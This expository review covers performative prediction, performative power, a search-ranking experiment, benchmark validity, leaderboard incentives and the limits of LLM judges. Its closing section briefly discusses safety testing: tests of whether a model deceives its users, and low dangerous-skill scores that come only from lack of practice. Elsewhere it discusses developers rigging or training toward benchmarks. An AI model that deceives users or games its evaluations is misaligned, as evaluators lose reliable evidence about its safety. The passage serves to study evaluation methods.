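A team rarely knows D(θ), and estimating it requires observing what people do under different models. Perdomo and colleagues did not have such data either, so their experiment combines the real records of 18,357 borrowers with reactions generated by a formula. Each simulated borrower could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and shifted them by ε times the model's weights in the direction that improved the score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. Of the values they tried, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so the condition was stricter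 than necessary in this case. The experiment checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about how strongly real borrowers react.

The framework also assumes that the map stays fixed, so that the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it. In reality, a recession can change default rates whatever the bank's model does. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add such outside causes:

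D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

P_t is a distribution at time t that the model does not influence, and α_t is its share of the data. The stable and optimal models now move over time. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ, after which the stable model may move again. If half of the data never react to the model, retraining therefore tolerates twice the sensitivity, but it falls behind if outside conditions change sharply from round to round. In simulations with credit data, a larger outside share helped when P_t was constant and hurt when it changed at random. Lee and Zrnic also computed people's reactions from a formula. Their theoretical result compares retraining with the moving stable models, which may themselves be poor.

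The main theorem also assumes that the team sees the whole distribution. The original paper extends it to finite samples, if the team draws a large enough new sample from the changed population each round. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when a team keeps retraining on one group and then releases the model to everyone. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted, while the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers in a navigation app's trial might follow its forecasts so closely that the forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere might avoid every road the app recommends.

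Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits on the resulting error with German employment records. Job centres can make their own forecasts wrong by giving training places to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, because the training helps some of them find work. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature after 14 days. If those changes are reactions to a model, its average loss in the whole population could exceed its training loss by up to about 0.3, at 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and the changed data account for the other 0.29. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The 0.3 is a worst-case limit, not a measured error, and the records contained no predictions.

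They conclude that the more a model changes its data, the less a team can learn from that data. They advise releasing the original model, before any retraining, and using the later data only to estimate how strongly people react. This gives the tightest guarantee possible under their theory, although a retrained model might still do better in practice.

### How far a platform can steer people

An operator can treat people's reactions as a nuisance or make use of them. In the coin example, the optimal model lowered its risk by pushing the outcome. A video platform could do something similar by recommending addictive content, which makes viewing easier to predict and to sell advertising against. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour in this way:

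P = the maximum over f of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people affected, and f is an action the firm could take, such as deploying a different model. For each person u, z(u) is their current data and z_f(u) is what it would be after the action. The measure is the largest average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) that any of the firm's possible actions could produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) applies it to traffic forecasts, where it would measure how much a platform could alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

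A firm with little performative power can do almost no better than learn from existing data, while a firm with a lot of it can also profit from steering people towards behaviour it prefers. In a theoretical model of strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power when it can personalize its decisions, and that competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce performative power to zero.

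Hardt and his colleagues designed performative power with competition law in mind. Regulators usually begin by defining a market, which is difficult for a platform that serves users, advertisers and sellers at once. Measuring performative power requires only an estimate of the effects of the firm's actions, and the effect of any single action gives a lower limit on the firm's power. But the measure doesn't show whether the firm's influence is harmful, and an investigator still has to choose which people, actions and outcomes to study.

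### The search engine experiment

In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this power in practice. They took their question from a European case against Google, in which a central issue was how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

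The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results at random before the page appeared, for instance by swapping the first two or hiding the advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks during their everyday searches, and 45,625 of those clicks remained after data cleaning.

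On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second result, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. It lost more than half when it moved down two places. For searches that brought up a box of shopping offers, the researchers also tested moving the top result down one place while showing the box and advertisements. That result received 66% fewer clicks than it did in its usual place on a page without the box or advertisements.

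The experiment also shows that a ranking can be close to performatively stable without being good. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its ranking only by clicks could find support for almost any order. Google's order was still better in one respect, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

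Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect clicks with market power by imagining a comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If the site lost an average of about 53% of those visitors, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30%, of its traffic. The 80% is close to a figure from the European case, but the 70% is an assumption, and the 53% comes from scaling down the 66% effect. The researchers had contacted the participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users. The main finding is more credible because the Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places. The results for Microsoft's Bing are much less certain because they are based on only about 600 searches.

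### Benchmarks that follow a model's failures

Test data can depend on models too. In a *dynamic benchmark*, people look for cases that the current model gets wrong, add them to the data and train the next model on the enlarged set. Developers train towards benchmarks, and one that keeps changing is meant to be harder for them to exhaust than a fixed test. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) shows mathematically that this procedure can stop yielding progress after a few rounds.

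A construction in their proofs shows how this can happen. Suppose training can reduce the error rate to 10% on any data, but no lower. The first model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. The benchmark adds weight to those 100, and the second model gets 90 of them right but makes 90 new mistakes elsewhere. The third model fails on the same ten cases that the second still missed, and on another 90 that the first two got right. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only on the ten cases they all miss, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

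Further rounds may not improve on that. The ten cases make up only a tenth of each model's failures, so a later model can get all ten wrong again and still reach 10% on the enlarged benchmark.

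## Benchmarks, model rankings and the evaluation of advanced AI

ImageNet, a fixed collection of labelled photographs, supported progress in image recognition for nearly a decade, although companies competed fiercely on it. Researchers proposed dynamic benchmarks because they doubted that a fixed test could stay useful for long. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) is about why fixed tests worked. In an essay on the same subject for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because practitioners broke the statistical rules for test data without the expected harm.

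Hardt argues that a model's accuracy rarely carries over to another dataset, even a similar one, but the ranking of models often does. He therefore treats rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of a benchmark.

### The ImageNot experiment

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gave early evidence that model rankings can hold on new data. It introduced a second test set for ImageNet, on which accuracies fell by 11% to 14% but the order of the models hardly changed. This was a mild test of external validity, the extent to which a finding on one dataset holds on others, because the new images came from the same source and showed the same classes of object.

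Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made the test much harder by building a dataset that matches ImageNet in size (1,000 classes with 1,000 examples each) but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. ImageNet has 147 categories of dogs, and human annotators checked its labels. For ImageNot, the researchers chose unrelated nouns outside ImageNet's classes. From billions of captioned web images, they selected those whose captions best matched each noun's dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a neural network could tell which one an image came from 97% of the time.

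They trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranged from AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, to recent ones such as ConvNeXt. Because they knew the expected ranking, they might have kept adjusting a model until it matched. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance, gave every model the same budget and widened the search only if a model failed to train.

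The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy was 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, while the best model's was 85% and about 60%. On both datasets, the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet.

This is strong evidence about large advances, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had been notable improvements, but weaker evidence about models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard. When they trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. They also note that an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found less orderly rankings on some small, older datasets.

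ImageNot's noisy labels did not spoil the ranking of models, because random label errors can lower accuracy scores without changing which model scores higher. Suppose two models are right 90% and 85% of the time on a task with two possible labels, and a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random. The first model's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the second's is 71%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, for finding the better of two models on a fixed labelling budget, it is better to collect one label for each of many examples than several labels for each of a few. This reasoning fails if the label errors favour one model, for example because it learned from the same annotators' mistakes.

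### Does a stable ranking measure the right thing?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks such as ImageNet lack construct validity when people treat them as measures of general abilities like "visual understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world. Any test contains a finite set of examples that somebody selected for some purpose.

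ImageNot does not resolve this objection, because two datasets can produce the same ranking if both reward the same shortcut. For instance, image models tend to use the background of a picture as a clue to the object in it, and a model that is better at this could rank higher on both datasets without being better at recognizing objects. Salaudeen and Hardt accordingly limit their claim to whether ImageNet was a sound guide for developing models, and they warn against extending the result to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do.

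*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that makers of language model benchmarks define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and justify the link between the benchmark and the phenomenon. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists weak construct validity among the systemic flaws of current practice. In his essay, Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world. His thesis helps a researcher choose between two network designs, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether the better one is good enough to use.

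### Models that have practised for the test

In the ImageNet competition, everyone trained on the same images. Developers of language models choose their own training data, mostly from the web, and outsiders usually don't know what is in it. One model may have been trained on thousands of exam-style questions and another on very few. Hardt compares the two models to a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a stronger one who did not.

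In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term *training on the test task* for training a model using only knowledge of what kind of task the test contains. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. Training on the test data itself is cheating. The researchers do not regard training on the test task as malpractice, but it makes scores hard to compare.

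Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for differences in models' earlier training on similar tasks by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. They applied this method to MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions. Before the correction, newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. After it, old and new models followed the same curve, so earlier training on similar tasks could explain the newer models' apparent advantage.

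The correction also affected claims about *emergence*, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, small models had seemed to lack the ability altogether. After all models received the same training for the task, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller model size, and most of the apparent jumps disappeared.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether the same correction would make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without fine-tuning on each benchmark's own training examples. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. According to Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, the average τ rose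 from 0.52 to 0.76 with fine-tuning. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed on an average of about 24% of model pairs before the correction and 12% after it.

This restores much of the stability that Hardt described for ImageNet, but the corrected ranking compares what models could achieve after some training, whereas most users use a model without training it further. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging performance in deployment. Greater agreement between benchmarks also does not prove construct validity, since fine-tuning might make all 24 benchmarks reward the ability to learn quickly from examples.

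### When many tasks share one ranking

Language models can attempt almost any task, so many leaderboards combine dozens of tests into one ranking. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two candidates without regard to the others, and avoid giving one voter all the power.

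Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks, and B beats A on the other two. Someone then adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A wins but ranks between B and A on the other two.

| Model | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | – | 2.6 |

B takes first place from A, although neither model has changed and C is the worst of the three. This could not happen if all five tasks ranked the models in the same order. Zhang and Hardt examined eleven benchmarks that combine ranks and seven that combine scores. In both groups, the more the order of the models varied across tasks, the more irrelevant changes affected the final ranking.

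Averaging scores instead of ranks stops C from affecting the order of A and B, but label noise can then reverse the combined ranking even when it doesn't change the order on either task. Suppose A leads by four points on one task and B leads by five on another, so B has the higher average. If a fifth of the labels on the second task are wrong at random, B's lead there shrinks to three points, as in the earlier example, and A moves ahead overall.

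Developers can also exploit the way a leaderboard combines results from its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on selected benchmark datasets as a form of election manipulation. Each dataset has a cost, and the problem is whether a developer with a limited budget can put its model first by training on some selection of them.

### Why developers keep training for the leaderboard

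In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse the competition as a game. The benchmark's designer sets the rules, and each developer then decides how much extra training to do for that test. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that extra training. The game has a *Nash equilibrium* if there is a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice.

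Suppose first place is worth 10 to each of two developers, second place is worth nothing, and the weaker model can overtake the stronger one at a cost of 2. If neither developer does any extra training, the weaker one gains 8 by training more. The stronger one then trains more too and regains the lead. Once catching up again costs more than first place is worth, the weaker developer gives up. The leader then no longer needs its extra training and stops too, which gives the weaker developer a reason to start again.

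Chen and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. An equilibrium exists only if, at every rank r below the first,

c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

where e_r is the least extra training that takes the model at rank r past the one above it, c is the cost of that training, and R is the reward for each rank. If the condition holds, nobody does extra training and the ranking matches the models' underlying quality. If it fails at even one rank, the game has no equilibrium. The authors conclude that leaderboards are less likely to settle on a wrong ranking than never to settle at all.

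The condition is most likely to fail when models have nearly equal scores, which happens as a benchmark nears *saturation*, when the best models solve almost all of it. Accuracy on the MNIST digits has reached 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). That is 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so a few images can determine the order. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found an increasingly crowded group of language models at the top of LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their particular strengths, which a single overall ranking would hide.

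Chen and colleagues propose the same remedy, fine-tuning every model before the test. Training has diminishing returns, so a developer gains little from training a model further after this fine-tuning. The researchers tested the remedy on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a benchmark on which models work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared fine-tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After every model had been fine-tuned for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps to change the ranking.

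The second number should be treated with caution because the researchers trained the models for about 3,000 steps, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated them more than a hundredfold. It is safer to conclude that overtaking becomes very expensive than to rely on the exact figure. The theory also assumes that developers know the quality of one another's models and that scores contain no noise. In Raman and colleagues' model, the reward rises smoothly with the share of votes won instead of jumping at each rank. An equilibrium can exist in that model without fine-tuning by the evaluator if the returns on investment diminish strongly enough.

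### The limit on LLM judges

All of these methods need correct answers to score against. For open-ended tasks, people have to grade each response, which is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges have biases, including a preference for their own output. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to correct a judge with a small number of human grades:

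estimate = H + w · (J_all − J_sample)

H is the model's accuracy on a random sample of answers graded by people. J_all is its accuracy on a much larger set of answers graded by the judge, and J_sample is its accuracy on the random sample when the judge grades it. The weight w determines how much the judge's grades count. If the judge's grades are much too high, the error appears in both J terms and cancels out.

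The correction removes the bias, but the human sample still limits the precision. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. With 1,000 human labels and a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. A correction using such a judge could lower it to about 0.89 points at best, the same as doubling the number of labels.

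Suppose, as a favourable case, that 80% of the answers are correct, that 80% of the judge's verdicts are also correct, and that the judge errs only by rejecting correct answers. It then accepts 60% of the answers, all of them correct, and rejects 40%, half of them correct. If the judge grades an unlimited number of answers for free, the best weight is w = ½ and the standard error is 1.00 points. The 1,000 human labels then give the same precision as 1,600 would without the judge. With w = 1, which gives the judge's grades full weight, the judge does not improve the estimate. Dorner and his co-authors found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

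The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, as when a strong new model grades an older one. It also doesn't matter when a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof, because correct labels are then easy to get. When answers are easier to check than to produce, a judge might grade more accurately than the model answers, even if it could not have produced the answers itself. The limit remains a problem when people have to decide what counts as a good answer and the new model is at least as reliable as its judge.

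### Hardt on advanced AI, and inferences for safety testing

Hardt's essay calls this last problem "existential", meaning that it threatens benchmarking. As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, he writes, researchers are running out of ways to test new ones. He thinks the field has avoided trouble mostly through luck and now needs to work out why its methods succeed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, presents him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt does not appear to have published a view on catastrophic risks from AI.

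Hardt's results apply to safety testing only by inference, but they could matter for decisions about releasing a model. A developer needs to know whether the model is safe enough, not just whether it is safer than the previous one, and that depends on its score rather than its rank. If scores carry over to new conditions less well than rankings do, the developer has to rely on the less reliable result.

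Giving every model the same practice before testing would help with some safety tests and spoil others. A model may score poorly on a test of dangerous skills only because it has not practised the task, and someone able to fine-tune it might easily give it that practice. Fine-tuning the model before the test would show whether lack of practice explains the low score. But if the test is meant to find out whether a model deceives its users, training it on examples of the test could change whether it does so.

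Developers may also have the same incentive to train for safety tests as they do for any leaderboard. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks play a growing part in regulation, so a good safety score can be worth money.

Because of the limit on judges, measuring rare failures can still take thousands of human labels. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in 99% of cases and an evaluator wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Without a judge, this takes about 9,900 human labels. With a judge whose verdicts are right at most 99% of the time, the evaluator needs about 5,000, even with the best correction.
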